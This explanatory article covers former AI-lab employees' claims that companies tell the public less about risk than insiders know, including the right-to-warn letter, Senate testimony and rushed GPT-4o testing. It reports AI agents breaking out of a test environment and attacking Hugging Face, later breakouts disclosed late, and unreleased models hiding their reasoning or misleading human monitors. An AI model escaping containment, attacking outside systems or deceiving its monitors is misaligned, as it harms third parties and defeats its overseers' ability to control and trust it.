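# Former AI company employees who say the public is told less about risk than insiders know

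## What insiders can see and what the public is told

Since 2024, former employees and board members of leading AI companies have said that the public hears less about the risks of AI than people inside the companies know or believe. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They have said so in an open letter asking for a "right to warn", Senate testimony, court filings and essays they wrote when they left. The companies dispute much of what they say. Their claims concern frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. The risks range from AI helping with weapons or cyberattacks to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

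### How a lab reviews a model before release

Each large lab follows roughly the same steps before releasing a model to the public. Staff test the model, outsiders test it, an internal group reviews the results, and management decides whether to release it.

Staff run capability tests to find out whether a model can do dangerous things, such as guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen or exploit a flaw in software. At OpenAI, they compare the results with the Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a given risk level. In a May 2024 safety update, OpenAI (2024) promised not to release a model above the "Medium" level until safeguards had brought its score back down. The company has since rewritten the levels. Outside experts also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful output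 from a model. More than 70 of them helped assess GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee with members from across the company, then reads the reports on the model's capabilities and makes a recommendation. Company leadership decides, and the board of directors oversees the decision. Because the group only advises, releasing a model against its advice would not by itself break the company's rules. Some later disputes concern a different body, the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review OpenAI's models before release.

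In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), said the company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4. This work included a preliminary check by a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure, so it released models gradually and improved the safeguards as it learned from real use, a policy the company calls iterative deployment. Under such a policy, a flaw found after release does not mean that anyone skipped a test.

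The public receives the framework, which sets out the rules in advance, and a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model. Executives add testimony, interviews, blog posts and lobbying letters. These sources leave out much of the detail. Altman told the Senate, for example, that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. The significance of that figure depends on which requests the testers tried, who graded the answers and what the model produced when it did not refuse.

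Some of the employees who condense safety findings for the public have become critics. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

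### What stays inside the company

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* indicates what outsiders normally lack. Published on 16 November 2026, it announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine the company's models and safeguards from within. According to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives them access, depending on the assignment, to saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and lets them talk to the responsible staff. Members of the public get none of this in raw form.

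The assessors see only part of what insiders can see, and only for a limited time. Six people from Apollo have four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the first engagement in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to have permission to speak with employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards yet exist, and that assessors may ask to speak with staff it has not approved in advance.

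Employees' dissent is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to see. A system card gives the company's conclusion, and an employee who disagreed with it may have said so only in an internal message. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rule from the Apollo agreement that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may make the refusal public.

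The public also knows less than insiders about security lapses. A Reuters story carried by NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, cites five people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI staff had warned leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In 2023 an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and now conducts regular reviews, which suggests that it once did not. Most of the critics in the story are anonymous, but it names two former OpenAI researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner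 wrote an internal memo in 2023 about the risk that China could infiltrate the company, and Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Labs publish system cards when they release models, so a model used only in-house may have none. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other firms have disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden how they reached their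 answers or given human monitors misleading explanations. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed the report and the companies' replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Bringing in outside investigators after an incident helps only to a degree. The three outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

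Employees know far more than the public, but their knowledge is uneven. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could look at projects far from their own work, although the company told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. A researcher could know the exact result of a test but not why management released the model anyway.

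### Five kinds of allegation

Former insiders have complained about quite different things. Suppose an invented lab is about to release a new model.

- A withheld finding: the company knew a specific fact about a risk and hid, delayed or denied it. Testers find that the model gives a novice correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Management reads the result and publishes a system card that reports no cause for concern.
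- A weak process: nobody assessed the risk properly. The virus test needs three weeks, the testers get four days, and the launch goes ahead with half the questions unasked.
- A difference in expectations: insiders privately expect larger or nearer dangers than the public hears about. Most of the lab's researchers think loss of control likely within ten years, while the chief executive tells a newspaper that AI is a tool like any other.
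- A broken commitment: the company promised a safeguard in public and did not keep the promise. The lab pledged to give outside testers a month with every model, and they never receive this one.
- A restriction on speech: the company makes it costly to talk. A departing tester must sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract clause that forbids her to criticise the lab, or lose her shares.

Only the allegation of a withheld finding requires that someone knew a damaging fact and kept it back. A restriction on speech does not show that there was anything to disclose, but it makes the silence of other insiders less reassuring.

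In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The company backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that ordinary whistleblower laws would have helped him little, because those laws protect people who report violations of the law and the risks he feared were not yet illegal. A bill to close that gap was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

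Dismissals raise a similar worry, though the facts are less clear. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed several safety staff by 1 October 2026, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

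### Who knew, and when

One event can support several of these charges. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleged that the company had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) summarizes the office as also alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different failings, because someone can ignore a sign only after seeing it. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI answered that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out for something every major lab has found.

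Suppose the invented lab's virus result enters a test log on 2 March, and the system card appears on 10 March without it. If the responsible manager read the log on 5 March, the lab withheld a finding. If nobody opened the log until 20 March, the card was wrong but honest, and the process was at fault. If the manager then says nothing until June, what began as carelessness becomes concealment from 20 March. A tester who quit in April might describe all three cases the same way, saying that the lab had the result and the public never heard about it.

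Anyone alleging concealment needs to establish when the company got the result, when someone with responsibility understood it, and when the company made its public statement. They also need to establish whether "the company knew" if only one junior tester did.

### OpenAI's board and its two safety teams

OpenAI's board was supposed to look after the public's interests from inside the company. In 2023 a nonprofit fully controlled the profit-making business. Altman told the Senate that each director owed a duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He also said the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

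On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The dispute was about what management told the board rather than the public. Several participants have since given sworn accounts, which Elon Musk's lawyers used against Altman in a 2026 trial over OpenAI's change of structure. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

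OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Its AGI Readiness team, under Miles Brundage, advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for such systems. OpenAI closed both teams in 2024.

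### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

The closing entry draws on Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes the Superalignment team and drops its non-disparagement terms |
| 4 June 2024 | Thirteen current and former frontier-lab employees publish the right-to-warn letter |
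| August 2024 | Two former OpenAI employees criticise the company's opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
| 17 September 2024 | Former insiders, among them former OpenAI director Helen Toner, testify to a Senate subcommittee |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes the AGI Readiness team |
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees offer an amicus brief, a filing by people outside the case, in Musk's lawsuit |
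| 15 May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
| January 2026 | OpenAI fires a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch; the company denies a link, as Sayidali and colleagues report |
| April–May 2026 | A federal court in Oakland hears Musk's case against OpenAI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
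| August 2026 | Outside investigators publish their findings on the attack |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman pledges "employee-like access" for independent evaluators |
| 16 September 2026 | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents |
| By 1 October 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni |
| 3 October 2026 | The Atlantic publishes David Robinson's essay on his resignation |
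| 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department announces the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of bugging a conference room, as NDTV reports |
| 31 October 2026 | The press reports the House Democrats' letter on whistleblowers |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI; OpenAI names its four outside assessors |
| 24 November 2026 | Axios reports staff warnings about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
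| 1 December 2026 | Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects of planned Democratic oversight in Congress |

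## The view that companies know more than they tell

Two texts from 2024 make the best case that AI companies know more about risk than they tell the public. In an open letter, thirteen current and former employees argued that outsiders cannot reliably learn what the companies know. In sworn Senate testimony, a former OpenAI director compared what people inside the companies expect from AI with what people in Washington believe. Neither text contains a secret test result, so the case depends on what a company could hide and why it might want to.

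### The right-to-warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published on 4 June 2024, had thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. Both signed by name, as did Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI. The remaining six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Their support lends weight to the argument but adds no inside information about OpenAI.

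The group formed after Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and the press covered his story. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached him and represented the signatories without charge, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

The signatories and the companies agree that advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The signatories argued that companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and doubted that special forms of corporate governance could change that. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier was an obvious example, though they did not name one.

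According to the letter's signatories, AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how large the various risks are. When the letter was written, the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. California has since passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI. The signatories did not think that companies could "all be relied upon to share it voluntarily". This wording allows that some companies might, and the letter does not accuse any company by name.

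If companies stay silent about risks, few other people know enough to speak up. The signatories wrote that current and former employees are among the few who can hold the companies accountable as long as governments exercise no effective oversight. Yet broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. The signatories also noted that whistleblower law does not cover risks that are not yet illegal, and some of them feared retaliation.

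The legal part of the argument is well supported. Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted that OpenAI's exit agreements would have barred former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner told the Senate hearing that, because of the gap in whistleblower law, an employee worried about a novel AI risk has to guess before she speaks whether it is enough of a financial matter for the securities regulator to protect her.

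The claim that AI companies know more than they tell is true, but it shows less than it seems to, because every company knows things about its products that it does not publish. The signatories argue that if the unpublished information were worse than what the public has heard, the public could not count on finding out. They never say that it is worse, and their argument does not depend on it.

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

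1. A company will neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and it will not punish such criticism by interfering with economic benefits that have already vested.
2. It will help to provide a process, anonymous in a way that people can verify, through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
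3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, provided that they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information needlessly, and that they should begin with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

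All of these concern who may speak, and none would require a company to publish a test result. The fourth would probably be the hardest for a company to accept, since management would have to tolerate a breach of confidence, and the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous hotline, according to a New York Times report reprinted by NZ Herald. A company hotline meets only part of the signatories' demand, because they also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts. AIWI reports that Google did not respond to requests for comment.

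### No hidden finding in the letter

The signatories cited only public statements by companies, governments and researchers, with no concealed test results or internal company documents. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) warned readers not to expect startling allegations and found just one specific complaint in the New York Times report that accompanied the letter.

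That complaint came from Kokotajlo, who told the newspaper that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Even if Kokotajlo's account is correct, it would show that the review process was weak, not that a company withheld a finding about risk.

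Confidentiality might explain why the letter gives so little detail. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to avoid new obligations when he left, but he had already signed an agreement when he joined. In a comment on *simeon_c's Shortform*, he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak". Another commenter said that people who have signed such agreements tend to share almost nothing about the organisation because they are unsure exactly what the agreements cover. Someone else objected that non-disclosure agreements are standard and leave people free to discuss what they learned in other ways. The four anonymous signatories inside OpenAI had another reason for caution, because a detail known to only a few colleagues could have identified them.

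The same restrictions prevent a reader from treating the letter as a hint of undisclosed findings. An OpenAI employee who had seen a damaging result that management buried could sign it, and so could a colleague under the same contract who had seen nothing of the kind and was simply worried about where the technology is heading. Neither could safely say more. If the two are equally likely to sign, a signature is not evidence of a buried result, and a reader who thought there was a one-in-five chance of one before seeing the signature should still think so afterwards.

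People who know of a buried result are plausibly more likely to sign the letter, because they have more reason to campaign for the right to reveal it. That would somewhat raise the chance that a signatory knows of one. But about three weeks before the letter came out, Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, wrote in the same discussion that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet though". He does not sound as if he had a particular document in mind. What he gave up is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he knew of a buried result. The other twelve signatories may have known things that he did not.

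Some critics blamed the signatories for the missing detail. In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for machine intelligence safety at Northwestern University, complained that they were worrying about a piece of paper when they should have been warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. He urged them to speak up and accept the consequences. But the companies had already published general warnings about such dangers. Outsiders lacked the particulars, which the contracts covered. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, a writer for Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint, calling his post vague and finding no proof or specific examples in it.

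### Toner's testimony to the Senate

Helen Toner described a gap between what insiders and the public know that could exist even if no company had hidden documents. She and three other witnesses testified under oath on 17 September 2024 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, chaired by Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as the senior Republican. The others were Saunders, former Google employee Margaret Mitchell and former Meta employee David Evan Harris (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Hawley said that executives at earlier hearings had a financial interest in their optimistic predictions, and that this panel would start to test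 them. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which covers rushed testing and poor security, reprints the right-to-warn letter as an appendix.

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until the upheaval over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. She was therefore not a neutral witness about Altman, but most of what she said concerned the whole industry.

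In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that the biggest disconnect between company insiders and outsiders concerned AGI, which she loosely defined as AI roughly as smart as a human. She said that people in public and policy discussions often treated it as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the leading companies were entirely serious about building it. Many of them thought they could do so within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. ChatGPT may have looked like a one-off leap to outsiders, but the researchers who built it saw it as one step in work they had been pursuing for years. Toner added that the people trying to build AGI also believed success could be incredibly dangerous. She found it jarring that companies with these expectations did not treat the safety of their systems, or the question of who should make decisions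 about them, with matching seriousness.

This is a difference in expectations. Toner based her claim on her time on the board and her industry contacts, and she offered no survey of what staff believe. Some of her evidence also fits poorly with the idea that companies hide their concerns. In a footnote, she quoted on-the-record statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, and by Altman, who described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". On her account, part of the problem was that policymakers had heard the warnings and taken them for fantasy or advertising.

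The insiders on the panel also held different views. According to the record published by Hendrix (2024) in *Transcript*, Saunders gave at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and said that many people at OpenAI talked in similar terms. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Harris thought the date mattered little, because the same laws would help with present and future harms. Toner said she did not know how long the world had to prepare.

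She was more direct about how companies prepare a release. They compete for customers, staff and capital, and they have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. As a result, she wrote, some companies fit in whatever safety work they can before a set launch date, instead of waiting to launch until the product meets a definite safety threshold. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She had also learned on OpenAI's board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

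When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, Toner cited Microsoft's launch of GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which was essentially Kokotajlo's allegation. She also cited GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event amid concerns inside the company that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments. She described both as publicly reported, and the GPT-4o launch came after she had left the board. She also said that confidentiality duties limited her answers, so it is unclear from her testimony how much she knew firsthand.

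Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the subcommittee that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and builds in safety monitoring. Asked whether this was accurate, Toner said one could characterise the company's activities that way, but "the question is how much is enough?" Somebody still has to decide who gets which information and when. Altman's statement would be true whether a safety team helped to conceive a product or received the finished product a couple of weeks before launch and did what it could.

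This exchange may be the most useful in the hearing because it shows how the public can know less than insiders without anyone lying. Mitchell added that larger tech companies have an incentive to report that their systems work well without explaining what that means or when people should not use them. Toner also said she had heard from people at several companies who wanted outside rules to protect them from market pressure, a sentiment she described as "please help us slow down". The companies themselves often argued that it was too early to regulate.

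She proposed six measures: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, public funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe, a system of independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability for harm.

### What remains hidden once companies admit the danger

One difficulty for this view is that AI companies have publicly acknowledged these risks, as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) itself states. A company determined to keep the public ignorant of catastrophic risk would be unlikely to do so. The letter's references quote OpenAI promising to operate "as if these risks are existential". They also quote Anthropic, which wrote that the consequences "could be dire" if a system more competent than human experts pursued goals in conflict with human interests. Google DeepMind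 thought it plausible that future systems could deceive people, develop weapons or take harmful actions that nobody intended.

But these are mostly statements about future systems or about AI in general. A carmaker can agree that driving kills people and still withhold the crash test results for its latest model. Toner's proposal for transparency requirements listed the subjects she thought developers should have to report on, which is a fair guide to what a general admission leaves out. The right-hand column gives examples of what an outsider might still not know.

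| Subject on Toner's list | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from dangerous or illegal material |
| Capability testing | Which dangerous tasks a particular model completed, and how hard the testers tried |
| Safety testing | How often the safeguards failed, and what the model produced when they did |
| Risk management practices | Who objected to a release, and why management overruled them |
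| Internal deployments | Which unreleased models the staff already use, and under what controls |
| Safety cases (a developer's reasoned argument that a system is safe enough) | Which untested assumptions the argument depends on |
| Real-world incidents | What went wrong or nearly did, and how long the company took to notice |

The Hugging Face attack and the slow disclosure of other breakouts have since shown the importance of internal deployments and real-world incidents. Even a company that has sincerely warned about loss of control for years can be slow to report a case of it.

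A company can also acknowledge a risk without saying how likely or how near its own people think it is. In 2024, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Readers could not have inferred those numbers from OpenAI's statement that it would treat the risks as existential. But they were one person's forecasts and do not show what OpenAI as a company had concluded.

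The gap between what insiders and the public expect from AI has probably narrowed since Toner testified. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026 with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nobody working at OpenAI at the time signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter by name. Policymakers would now find it harder to dismiss the insiders' fears as a fringe opinion or claim not to have heard them. But even senior employees' signatures are much less useful for learning how a particular model performed in its tests.

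## The view that safety work is rushed and under-resourced

Many of OpenAI's critics say that it sets launch dates first and fits the safety work in afterwards, and that it gave too few resources to the teams preparing for more dangerous systems. These critics do not claim that the company is hiding a damning test result. If they are right, the public hears too little about the risks partly because the company has not found out enough about them itself.

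### Saunders's sworn testimony

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which later became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. He made several claims to the Senate that September, some of which he was better placed to know about than others.

Saunders said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous capabilities, and he saw a real risk that it would miss one in a future system. He credited the company with pioneering some of these tests, and he never said that it had found a danger and kept quiet. The one alarming result he cited was that the new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published that result itself in o1's system card a few days earlier, seven months after Saunders left.

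He didn't name a rushed launch in his written statement, but under questioning he explained how he thought rushing happened. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, he said the company often starts telling customers when it will ship a product before it decides how much safety work to do, and that this decision is subject to office politics.

Saunders said that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4, though he did not claim that anyone did. He attributed this to an internal goal called "maintaining research velocity", which he said made the company reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow researchers down.

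The vulnerabilities he described are the closest thing in his testimony to a withheld finding, because OpenAI was telling the public that it took security seriously. But he did not say who in management knew about them, or when. In 2026, Reuters reported staff warnings, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. The warnings suggest that leaders had at least heard the general complaint.

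He also told the senators that the leaders of Superalignment and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The team's members "had to figure it out as we went along", he said. More computing power might have helped them, but nobody had a proven method of control that OpenAI was failing to use.

Two other witnesses explained how a company can neglect safety work without anyone deciding to. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said that nobody gets promoted for preventing bad headlines, so safety specialists tend to stay junior and have little influence. David Evan Harris recalled meeting someone early in his time at Facebook who avoided safety teams because their best result was that nothing happened, which is hard to put in a performance review.

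How much this matters depends on how fast the technology advances. When Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI did enough to vet its products, she said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions of its own progress were correct, and somewhat less concern if they were wrong. Saunders thought someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, which helps explain why he found the same shortcomings so alarming.

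### Leike's resignation and the two closed teams

Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, made much the same complaint when he resigned as co-head of Superalignment in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts on X, where he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and wanted much more of its effort to go into preparing for the next generation of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which supports Saunders's account. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

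When asked about these posts at the hearing, Saunders took Leike to mean that OpenAI was unready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. The company would have to protect such a model from theft before it knew what the model could do. It would also need a defense against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get help that a developer has tried to block. Saunders said every AI system was vulnerable to them. These problems were not secret, and Leike was mostly objecting to how OpenAI spent its time and money before more dangerous models arrived.

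OpenAI closed Superalignment within days of his departure and said it would integrate the work across its research teams. According to press reports that year, the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman, and Kokotajlo told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. Schulman, however, who joined Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in the field.

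Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024, and the company dispersed his team as well. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. The company said it fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, later testified in Musk's lawsuit.

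A company can continue the same safety work after reorganising its staff, so the team closures alone are weak evidence of neglect. The evidence is stronger because Leike, who ran one of the teams, had complained about resources just before OpenAI closed it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The clearest example of hurried testing is OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o, the first major model it assessed under its Preparedness Framework. Three anonymous people said in a July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by management. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

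A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the timing of the tests had been "squeezed". He said that a week was sufficient to complete them, but that this was "not the best way to do it". He also said that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the results were alarming. The team did dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had initially held back some multimedia features and would allow more time in future.

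The two sides agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Nobody in the report claims that the tests found anything dangerous. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new framework as an afterthought. The fallback plan is a fair answer to the suspicion that OpenAI would have launched the new version whatever the tests found, but it would have helped only if a week was long enough to find a problem.

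In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true of some tests and not others. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but an expert looking for hidden abilities in a model needs time to learn how it behaves.

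Hurried testing makes a clean result less reassuring, even if everyone reports it honestly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a one-in-ten chance of having some dangerous ability, and that a thorough test would detect it nine times out of ten. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If a rushed test would detect the ability only half the time and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. A system card could describe both results in the same words, so readers could tell them apart only if the company also disclosed how long the testers had and how hard they tried. The public learned about GPT-4o's single week of testing from anonymous staff, two months after the launch.

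### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he would be one of the people most likely to know if the company had published misleading ones. He left after three and a half years, and The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026.

Robinson accuses OpenAI of a lack of care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. None of the detailed press accounts of the essay mentions a claim that a system card omitted or softened a finding, and reporters are unlikely to have left out such a charge from the man responsible for the cards. He did not present his former colleagues as dishonest, either. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that they "are smart, work hard,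 and try to make good choices".

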